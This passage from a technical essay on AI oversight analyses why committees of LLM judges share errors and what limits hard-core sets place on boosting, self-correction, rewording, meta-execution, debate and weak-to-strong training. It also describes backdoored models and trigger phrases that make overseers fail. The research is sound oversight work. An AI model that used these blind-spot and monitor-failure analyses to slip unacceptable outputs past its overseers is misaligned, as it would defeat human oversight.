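A committee of different models might do better, since its members could have high values of p(x) on different items. Simply adding members helps only as far as this is true. (Training each new member on the errors of earlier ones is a different method.)

Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one public set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

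These figures don't carry over directly to yes-or-no verdicts, because two wrong verdicts on the same item are always identical. The relevant measure for an accept-or-reject committee is how often its members are wrong about the same items. Kim and colleagues do show one way that shared mistakes affect oversight. When they used one model's answers as the key for marking other models, the accuracy of weaker models was overstated, because a wrong answer was marked right whenever the key contained the same mistake.

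Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar effect when judges marked free-form answers. They measured how much more similar two models' answers were than their accuracy would produce by chance. Across nine judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it averaged 0.84. Accurate models resemble accurate judges, which explains part of this correlation, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and they warn of shared blind spots in AI oversight.

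Later work measured committees of judges directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes that would give the same variance as n correlated ones is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ̄)

where ρ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With ρ̄ at 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The committee was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. In two further datasets the best member beat the committee, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

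Some of these joint errors may be disputes about the right answer. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct and deliberately included items on which the annotators disagreed, so nine judges could all disagree with a narrow human majority without sharing a blind spot.

The newest judges make fewer errors, but their errors are more correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their average error correlation was 0.56, and they made joint errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote of the three was right on 93.3% of pairs, about one point above their average accuracy. On 300 pairs about safety, the majority vote was right on 68%, three points below the judges' average. Ten judges built from small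 open-weight models had a lower average error correlation, 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent votes.

The multiple grows as errors become rarer. If two judges each had a failure rate of 1% and the same correlation of 0.56, they would both be wrong on 0.56% of items, which is 56 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Wrong reference labels can create some of this correlation, because judges who answer a mislabelled item correctly are all marked wrong. If 2% of the labels were wrong and judges otherwise erred independently on 6% of items, their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.2.

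The items that frontier judges get wrong together don't seem to be ones that every weaker judge also gets wrong. Hossain and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier and open-weight judges. Given their average accuracies, this implies that an open-weight judge was wrong on roughly 43% of the items a frontier judge got wrong, compared with 34% of all items. The open-weight judge was therefore right on more than half of the frontier judge's errors, though nobody could have told from the votes alone which errors those were.

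Two other studies also show that a majority vote can miss answers that some committee members know. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) tested how many verdicts a judge needs to pick the same winner as human voters, using 23 pairs of AI systems for which the voters had a clear preference. Claude Opus 5.5 failed on eight pairs at every number of verdicts tested, and GPT-6 Luna failed on 16. Two cheaper judges each failed on one pair and needed 25 verdicts on each of the others. A majority vote of the five judges failed on three pairs. More verdicts reduce a judge's noise, but these failures came from bias.

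Voting can work when the voters make different errors. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that identify members of the public in recordings of council meetings. All three use the same underlying model but give it different examples to compare with. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were unique to it, and the majority vote was 87.7% accurate, better than any of the three alone. So even one model can supply partly independent votes if its input changes between them.

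Li and Hai also estimated how far the error could fall with an unlimited number of judges. They imagine that each verdict comes from a numerical score with a part shared by all judges and a private part. If the shared part accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance (this is not the same as the error correlation above) and each judge has accuracy a, the error of the majority tends to

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a)/√ρ)

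where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For open-weight models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. At this value, judges with an accuracy of 80% would still be wrong 14% of the time as a committee, and judges with an accuracy of 99% would be wrong 0.13% of the time.

The second figure may be too optimistic for an overseer with a distinct blind spot, because the formula assumes that difficulty varies smoothly between items. When fitted to the second overseer in the table, which has a coin-flip region, the formula gives a floor of about 0.5%, but the true floor is 1%. Estimates based on pairwise correlations can therefore understate the error that remains after a vote.

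### Long tasks

Even a 1% error floor makes at least one mistake likely on a long task. If 100 items are drawn independently from D, the verdicts are all correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, as in the earlier chain of a hundred decisions.

Some results can stay nearly correct despite errors. For example, an estimate of the share of acceptable items would be off by at most about one percentage point on average. A result that depends on parity, such as whether the number of unacceptable items among the 100 is even or odd, is at the other extreme because each error reverses it, so two errors cancel out.

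The hard-core set gives a simple way to calculate the chance of getting the parity right. Take the concentrated overseer, which is always right outside its coin-flip region of density 2%. None of the 100 items falls in the region with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.133, and the parity is then certain to be right. Otherwise at least one label is a coin flip, which makes the parity a coin flip too, however reliable the other 99 verdicts are. The total is

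0.133 + 0.867 × 1/2 ≈ 0.57

This is higher than 0.37 because errors can cancel out, but it is not much better than guessing.

The uniform overseer has the same chance of 0.57 if it judges each item separately, since an even number of independent errors has probability (1 + 0.98¹⁰⁰)/2. The hard-core set adds a limit on every overseer in the class, including those that look at all 100 items together and never judge them one by one. This is Yao's XOR lemma. Akbari (2011), in *Hardness Amplification*, derives it from a hard-core set of density 2δ. In the notation used here, no overseer within the size limit gets the parity of k labels right with probability above

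1/2 + (1 − 2δ)ᵏ/2 + ε

Suppose, for contradiction, that some overseer exceeds this limit. Even if it is always right when no item falls in the region, it must be right more than 1/2 + ε of the time when at least one does. By averaging, this remains true for some fixed choice of the other 99 items as the last item varies over the region. Someone could then store those 99 items and the parity of their true labels in the overseer. Given a new item from the region, the modified overseer would work out the parity of all 100 labels and compare it with the stored parity to get a verdict on the new item. It would be right on more than 1/2 + ε of the region. The modified overseer is only slightly larger than the original, so this contradicts the assumption that the region is hard-core.

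The size limit covers the overseer's computation for the whole list, not for each item. As with the lemma itself, this limit is lower than the one at which developers would have to show that the task is 1%-hard. When ε is 0.1, it is lower by a factor of several hundred. The calculation also assumes that the items are unrelated. If all 100 came from the region 2% of the time and none did the rest of the time, the overseer would get the parity right 99% of the time.

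Repeating each judgement helps the uniform overseer but not the one with the coin-flip region. With three runs on each of the 100 items, the uniform overseer's error per item falls to 0.03%. Its chance of getting every verdict right rises from 37% to 97%, and its chance of getting the parity right also rises to 97%. The other overseer's chances stay at 37% and 57%.

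## Methods that change the overseers or the questions

Running the same overseer again on the same item can't correct an error it makes on most runs. Developers can instead use a different overseer, or ask the same one about other items whose answers determine the answer to the first. Both approaches need information that the original verdicts lack, and a hard-core set restricts where that information can come from.

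### Committees trained on past errors

Committees of existing models often fail because their members make the same mistakes. Boosting, the method behind Impagliazzo's proof, chooses each new member for its accuracy on items that earlier members got wrong. Robert Schapire's original 1990 version needs only three members, so a reader can work through it by hand.

Suppose developers know the true labels of 10,000 items, and overseer A is wrong on 100 of them. They give each of A's errors a weight of 1 and each of the other 9,900 items a weight of 1/99. Each group then has a total weight of 100, so A's weighted accuracy is 50%. The developers then train an overseer B to exceed 50% under the same weighting. Suppose B is right on 60 of A's 100 errors but wrong on 99 of the other items. The remaining 9,801 items, which B gets right, have a total weight of 99, so B's weighted accuracy is (60 + 99)/200,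 or 79.5%. Its unweighted failure rate is 1.39%, which is higher than A's 1%.

The developers train a third overseer, C, on the 159 items where A and B disagree. If C is right on 127 of them, a majority vote of the three is wrong only on the other 32 and on the 40 items that A and B both get wrong, so the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.72%.

All of this requires true labels. In the version that Klivans and Servedio describe, an item's weight depends on how many committee members have been right about it, and counting them requires knowing the right answer. In a hard-core region, overseers in the class can't supply that answer. Using the committee's own majority as the label would make matters worse. If members A and B are wrong about an item and C is right, C counts as mistaken, and the next round trains a new member to agree with A and B.

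The labels therefore have to come from a better source, such as specialists with more time, and be very accurate. Barak and colleagues showed that boosting reaches a failure rate of δ if developers can find a member that beats chance by a fixed margin under every weighting of density δ or more. No item's weight exceeds 1, so if a share η of the labels is wrong, the mislabelled items can make up as much as η/δ of such a weighting. If the target failure rate is 0.1% and 0.05% of the labels are wrong, the mislabelled items could account for half of the weight.

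The target also affects how many labels developers need. If they draw ordinary items and keep each with a probability equal to its weight, a density of 0.1% means keeping one in 1,000, so they would have to label about a million items to collect 1,000 for training. The labeling may still be worthwhile, because they could reuse the labels in later rounds and the finished committee works without them.

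The hard-core lemma limits how far boosting can lower the failure rate. Suppose that a region of density 2δ is hard for all overseers up to the size of the whole committee. The committee is then one of these overseers, so by the earlier density calculation its failure rate is at least 2δ(1/2 − ε), or (1 − 2ε)δ. With δ at 1% and ε at 0.1, this lower bound is 0.8%, so the 0.72% in the example would be impossible. As ε shrinks, the bound approaches δ.

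A region that is hard only for single members doesn't impose this floor. If three overseers are each right on half of the region, then with luck two of them could be right on three-quarters of its items and none on the rest, so their majority vote would be wrong on a quarter of the region, or 0.5% of all items. But boosting is unlikely to find such a committee, because it tests one candidate at a time and each candidate does no better than chance on the region.

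### Self-correction

Self-correction keeps the unreliable overseer and asks it about random items related to the one in question. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1990) introduced the method for programs that compute mathematical functions, in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems*. In their scheme, a tester checks whether a program is good enough, and a corrector then repairs it (Warmbrand 2003, *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*).

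The simplest case is a linear function, for which f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). It follows that for any r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

An example is f(x) = 3x on the whole numbers from 0 to 100, with addition that wraps around at 101 as hours do at 12. If a program computes f correctly except at 7, where it always returns 0 instead of 21, running it on 7 again doesn't help. With r = 40, the program correctly returns f(47) = 40 and f(40) = 19, and subtracting gives the right answer, 21. The procedure runs the program on 7 for only two of the 101 possible values of r, 0 and 7.

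The same reasoning works wherever the errors are. For a fixed x and a uniformly random r, the sum x + r is also uniformly random, because each possible sum comes from exactly one r. So each of the two calls is wrong with probability δ. The chance that at least one call is wrong is therefore at most 2δ on every item, as *Randomness and Computation, Lecture 2* (Rubinfeld and Chronis, 2006) shows for an equivalent formula. This bound only adds the two error probabilities, so it holds even though the calls depend on each other.

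After this step, voting works because every item's error rate is at most 2δ. If δ is 1%, no item has an error rate above 2%, and a majority vote over five random values of r is wrong less than 0.01% of the time. The method needs δ to be below 1/4 so that 2δ is below one half.

Self-correction works even when the overseer has a hard-core set. The vote over five values of r makes ten calls to the overseer, and it is almost always right even on items inside the region, because each call has only a 2% chance of landing there. So if the function is linear and one overseer has a failure rate of 1%, the task is not 1%-hard for overseers a little over ten times as large, and the region can be hard only for overseers smaller than that.

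Developers can also test whether an overseer is close to linear without knowing any true labels. They pick x and y at random and check whether its answers satisfy f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). Rubinfeld and Chronis state that a program that fails this check on a share t < 1/16 of pairs agrees with some linear function on at least 1 − 2t of the items. A program that fails more often may be far from linear even if it passes on most pairs. Coppersmith gives an example that passes on seven-ninths of pairs, although the closest linear function agrees with it on only a third of the items. A program can also be perfectly linear but wrong, for example if it computes 4x instead of 3x. Developers could detect this with a few labelled items, since two different linear functions agree on at most half of the items.

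Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, applied the idea to backdoors, which are faults deliberately planted in a model. In their example, a tax authority buys a model that correctly classifies 90% of tax returns. Its maker has built it so that a small change to any fraudulent return, such as abbreviating the address differently, will get the return approved. Earlier work had shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such a backdoor can be impossible to detect, but Goldwasser and colleagues remove it without detecting it.

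One of their methods handles labels that are nearly a linear function of n numerical inputs. To estimate the label of an input x, it picks two random points on a line through x. The points depend on each other, but each has the same distribution as an ordinary input, so the model is probably right about both. The method extrapolates linearly from the model's two answers to x, and takes the median of many such estimates. The result can be less precise than the model's answers, because small inaccuracies at the two points can grow by a factor proportional to n. For polynomials of degree d, the method uses d + 1 points, and the factor is about (nd²)ᵈ.

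The only thing the guarantee requires of the model is good average accuracy, which developers can measure. But it also assumes that the true labels nearly follow a known kind of rule. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some structure is necessary, because if the labels are completely random, querying the model is no more useful than collecting new labelled examples.

Some tasks have enough structure even though nobody designed them for self-correction. Hirahara and Shimizu (2023), in *Hardness Self-Amplification*, studied several, including the planted clique problem. To judge a graph, one can place it at a random position inside a larger random graph and judge the larger one instead. Each small graph is thus linked to all the larger graphs it might become. They prove that these links are spread so evenly that a limited set of badly judged large graphs can't receive most of the links from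 many small ones. As a result, an efficient test with any constant advantage over guessing on the larger graphs can be turned into an efficient and almost always correct test for the smaller ones.

Shimizu and Yasunaga prove a similar result for counting triangles in a graph. If a circuit is right on a share α of random graphs, then there is a randomized circuit that is right at least two-thirds of the time on every graph. The randomized circuit is larger than the original by a factor of roughly log(1/α)/α², and the proof doesn't give an efficient way to build it.

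### Rewording a question

For a language-model overseer, the nearest equivalent may be to reword an item several times and take a vote. The rewordings should all have the same correct verdict, so combining the answers requires no arithmetic beyond counting votes. But the rewordings all resemble the original. Goldwasser and colleagues point out this weakness in randomized smoothing, a defence that queries a model at points close to the input. An attacker can corrupt the model's answers at all of those points without noticeably affecting its overall accuracy.

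Voting over rewordings gives a weaker guarantee than self-correction. Let m(x) be the overseer's average chance of error over the rewordings of x. A vote over many rewordings is right if m(x) is below one half. If rewording a random item from D gives another random item from D, m(x) still averages δ, so it can reach one half on up to a 2δ fraction of the items. Repeating the original question has the same worst case. Self-correction keeps the error at or below 2δ on every item.

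Whether rewording does better than this depends on what the items in the blind spot have in common. If an overseer fails whenever it reads a certain phrase, most rewordings will omit the phrase and the vote will be right. If it misses a certain kind of flaw in programs, renaming variables and rewriting comments won't remove the flaw, so every version stays in the blind spot.

### Judging in small pieces

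Christiano proposed meta-execution in 2016 to limit an attacker's control over what any one judge sees. Some copies of the judge each read a small piece of the input, and others work from their reports, so no copy reads the whole input. In the case of his agent that fails on reading "not playing solitaire", one copy could see a single word and answer questions about it. Another could treat the sentence as a claim that some x has some property y, and ask further copies about x and y as needed. The system might then understand the sentence even though no copy had read the three words together.

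An attacker still chooses the input, but most of what a copy reads now comes from other copies. Those copies can vary their wording at random, which makes it hard for the attacker to force them to produce a particular rare phrase. Christiano accepted that random wording would not help against a common trigger such as "one more", because the copies would soon write it themselves.

The proposal assumes that many copies can reach a sound judgement by working on small pieces while still pursuing the right aims. Christiano called this the largest uncertainty, and he expected that even if it worked, it would be hard to tell whether security had improved. A persuasive but wrong argument might convince the copies both when they examine it step by step and when they review that examination. The difficulty of finding such an argument would then limit the system's security, however many rounds of amplification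 it went through. Christiano was unsure whether an argument that survived so much checking should count as misleading.

He later added a note that meta-execution cannot work on its own, though he still considered the basic approach plausible. One reader objected that a bureaucracy of well-behaved agents would not necessarily behave well.

Splitting up the work can defeat a hard-core set that exists because each judge reads too little. In the parity example, 20 copies could each read one step and report whether it reverses the sign, and another copy could count the reversals. The system as a whole reads every step, so the region is no longer hard for it. Accuracy on each piece matters a great deal, however. If each report is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the final verdict is right with probability

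(1 + 0.98²⁰)/2

or about 83%. Taking the majority of three independent runs for each report would raise this to 99.4%.

If a region is hard for every overseer as large as the whole system, no way of dividing the work can help. A region of density 2% is also too common for random wording to avoid, as is the phrase "one more".

### Debate with a right to reject

In debate, one AI system, Alice, argues for a claim and another, Bob, tries to refute it. The argument narrows until it depends on questions that a human judge can answer. The rule that Hilton and Irving proposed for UK AISI lets Bob overrule some of the judge's answers:

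1. Bob chooses a classifier R that marks certain questions for rejection.
2. R may mark at most a share ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ.
3. When the debate reaches an unmarked question, the judge's answer stands.
4. When it reaches a marked question, Bob replaces the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

Hilton and Irving state that if both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument robust to errors on a share ε of questions. This protects against false claims because, if the judge is wrong on at most ε of the questions, Bob can mark exactly those and supply the right answers, so a claim that depends on the judge's mistakes will lose.

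Alice can also lose when her claim is true. Suppose the answer to any one of several separate questions would prove her claim, and each question has probability 0.1% under μ. With ε at 1%, Bob can mark ten of them, so Alice needs at least eleven. If each question has probability one in a billion, Bob can mark ten million.

The halting-oracle objection is an extreme case of this. Bob can replace every answer relevant to the program, so Alice loses even when she is right, unless she can prove the claim without the oracle. The reader who raised the objection assumed that Bob chooses R after seeing the claim, which Hilton and Irving's practical version allows. Irving's suggestion for setting ε does not answer the objection, because the relevant questions take up so little of μ that Bob could mark them all even if ε were somewhat lower.

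Self-correction is an example of a robust argument. Suppose Alice claims a value for a linear function at x. After Bob has fixed R, the protocol picks r at random, and the debate then needs the judge's answers at x + r and r. If μ is uniform, the probability that Bob has marked either point is at most 2ε, so he can rarely interfere. For most questions people would want to debate, nobody knows a comparable way to spread out the evidence.

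The protocol also depends on the choice of μ. If μ is the natural distribution and trained debaters steer towards questions that are rare under it, as UK AISI warns, Bob may be able to replace every answer in the debate. That protects against the judge's errors but may leave Alice unable to prove anything. If μ is the distribution of questions that debates produce, Bob can replace only a share ε of the answers, which is too few if people get more than a share ε wrong.

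A classifier covering every possible question is also too large for Bob to write down. In the practical version, the developers save a snapshot of Bob after he has seen the claim, and call it Cliff. Whenever a question comes up, they ask Cliff whether to reject it and then reset him, so that earlier questions can't affect his answer. They also test him on random questions from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance. Hilton and Irving considered building him up gradually during the debate but didn't see how, because different branches of the argument can raise overlapping questions.

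The result for unlimited debaters does not carry over to limited ones. Hilton and Irving note that if the debaters are small circuits, Bob can mark only sets of questions that have an efficient description. They expect that one could still say something meaningful about this case, but are not confident.

The hard-core lemma makes this problem more specific. Suppose the judge is right on half of a hard-core region. Let a be the share of the judge's errors there that Bob marks, and b the share of the judge's correct answers there that he marks. Reversing the judge's answer on every marked question would give an overseer with an accuracy in the region of

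1/2 + (a − b)/2

If this combined overseer belongs to the class and the lemma's margin is 0.1, then a − b is at most 0.2. To mark every error in the region, Bob must therefore also mark at least 80% of the correct answers there. For a region of density 2%, this means Bob marks at least 1.8% of all questions, although the judge is wrong on only 1%. Bob must also be able to recognize the region, which may be impossible for a debater of limited size.

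### Students that correct their teachers

A strong model that learns from a weak overseer's verdicts is sometimes more accurate than the overseer. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains when this should happen. It gives each item a set of neighbours, such as its paraphrases, and assumes that the strong model usually gives neighbours the same label. If the items that the overseer gets wrong have many neighbours that the overseer gets right, the strong model can't copy the mistakes without also mislabelling those neighbours.

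Their expansion condition makes this precise. Consider all items with the same true label, and let U be a set of items that the teacher labels correctly. The condition requires that

(share of the teacher's errors that have a neighbour in U) > c × (share of the teacher's correct items that are in U)

for every U above some minimum size on which a possible student would be both right and stable. Stable means that the student gives all of an item's neighbours the same label as the item. A larger c means closer links between errors and correct items.

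Let α be the teacher's error rate on these items, which must be below one half. Let d be the share on which the student disagrees with the teacher, and u the share on which the student is not stable. If the student follows the teacher closely enough, its own error rate is at most

2αu/(1 − 2α) + d + α(1 − 3c/2)

Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students that give most neighbours, rather than all, the same label.

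They tested the theory on film reviews with a deliberately crude teacher. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if it occurred less often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. The student was a simple classifier built on a pretrained language model. On negative reviews, where they measured c at 0.85, the teacher's error rate was 11% and the student's was 4%. On positive reviews, where c was only 0.50, the teacher's error rate was 33% and the student's was 35%. A tighter version of the bound limited the student's error rate to 5% on negative reviews and 37% on positive ones, so it correctly indicated where to expect an improvement.

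This evidence comes from one small task. Lang and colleagues could not feasibly check the condition for every relevant set, so they searched for the worst set with a heuristic, and the true value of c could be lower. To find a correctly labelled neighbour of a misjudged review, they told GPT-4 to reword the review to include the word that would make the teacher's rule give the right answer. Suitable rewordings therefore existed, but the experiment does not show that a vote over ordinary rewordings would have found them.

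For an overseer that is wrong 1% of the time on both kinds of item, the basic bound guarantees only a modest gain. Even with c at 1, it guarantees only that a fully stable student that disagrees with the overseer on 1% of items has an error rate of at most 0.5%. The guarantee is no stronger when the student has in fact corrected every mistake.

A hard-core set also limits a student that belongs to the class. However it is trained, its failure rate has the same floor as a boosted committee's, which is 0.8% when δ is 1% and ε is 0.1. The expansion condition with c at 1 would imply a failure rate of 0.5% for such a student, so the condition cannot hold. A student can correct the errors in the hard-core set only if it is outside the class, either because it is larger or because it already has knowledge that the class lacks.

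### Referring unsure items

An overseer can also pass the items it is unsure about to a stronger judge. Let s be the share of items that it refers, g the share of its errors that are among them, and e the stronger judge's failure rate on the referred items. The combined failure rate is

(1 − g)δ + s·e

In the earlier example of a calibrated overseer, 1% of items were unclear and accounted for half of all errors. Referring them to a judge that is wrong on 10% of them lowers the failure rate from 1% to 0.6%. But the whole unclear group was a hard-core region, so a second judge from the same class as the first would also be wrong on about half of those items, and the failure rate would stay at about 1%. Referral therefore needs a judge with more computation or more information than the first.

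It also needs the overseer to show doubt on the items it gets wrong. In that example, most of the remaining errors were among the 80% of items that looked acceptable, and the stronger judge would have to check about 200 of those items to find each error.

The film-review experiment shows that a stronger model can be useful on items that a weaker one leaves undecided. The student received no labels for reviews the crude rule left undecided, but it misclassified only 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones.

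The ideal overseer for referral would never be wrong, but would sometimes answer that it didn't know. Hirahara and Shimizu call such an algorithm errorless, and they show that extending it to every input takes less computation than extending one that makes mistakes. From an errorless triangle counter that answers on a share a of random graphs, they obtain one that works on every graph, using computation that grows roughly as 1/a. For a solver that makes mistakes on a related yes-or-no problem and beats guessing by a, the computation grows roughly as 1/a², because it must answer enough times for the majority to be reliable, whereas one answer from an errorless solver is enough.

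Referral could also change what a policy learns. Training would remove unacceptable outputs that make the overseer unsure, because the stronger judge would reject them, but it would leave errors that the overseer confidently accepts. The overseer would refer fewer items during training, even if the policy produced as many confidently accepted errors as before. Developers could check for these errors by sending the stronger judge a random sample of confident approvals. For the calibrated overseer above, one million items would include 800,000 such approvals, and a 1% sample would contain about 40 errors.
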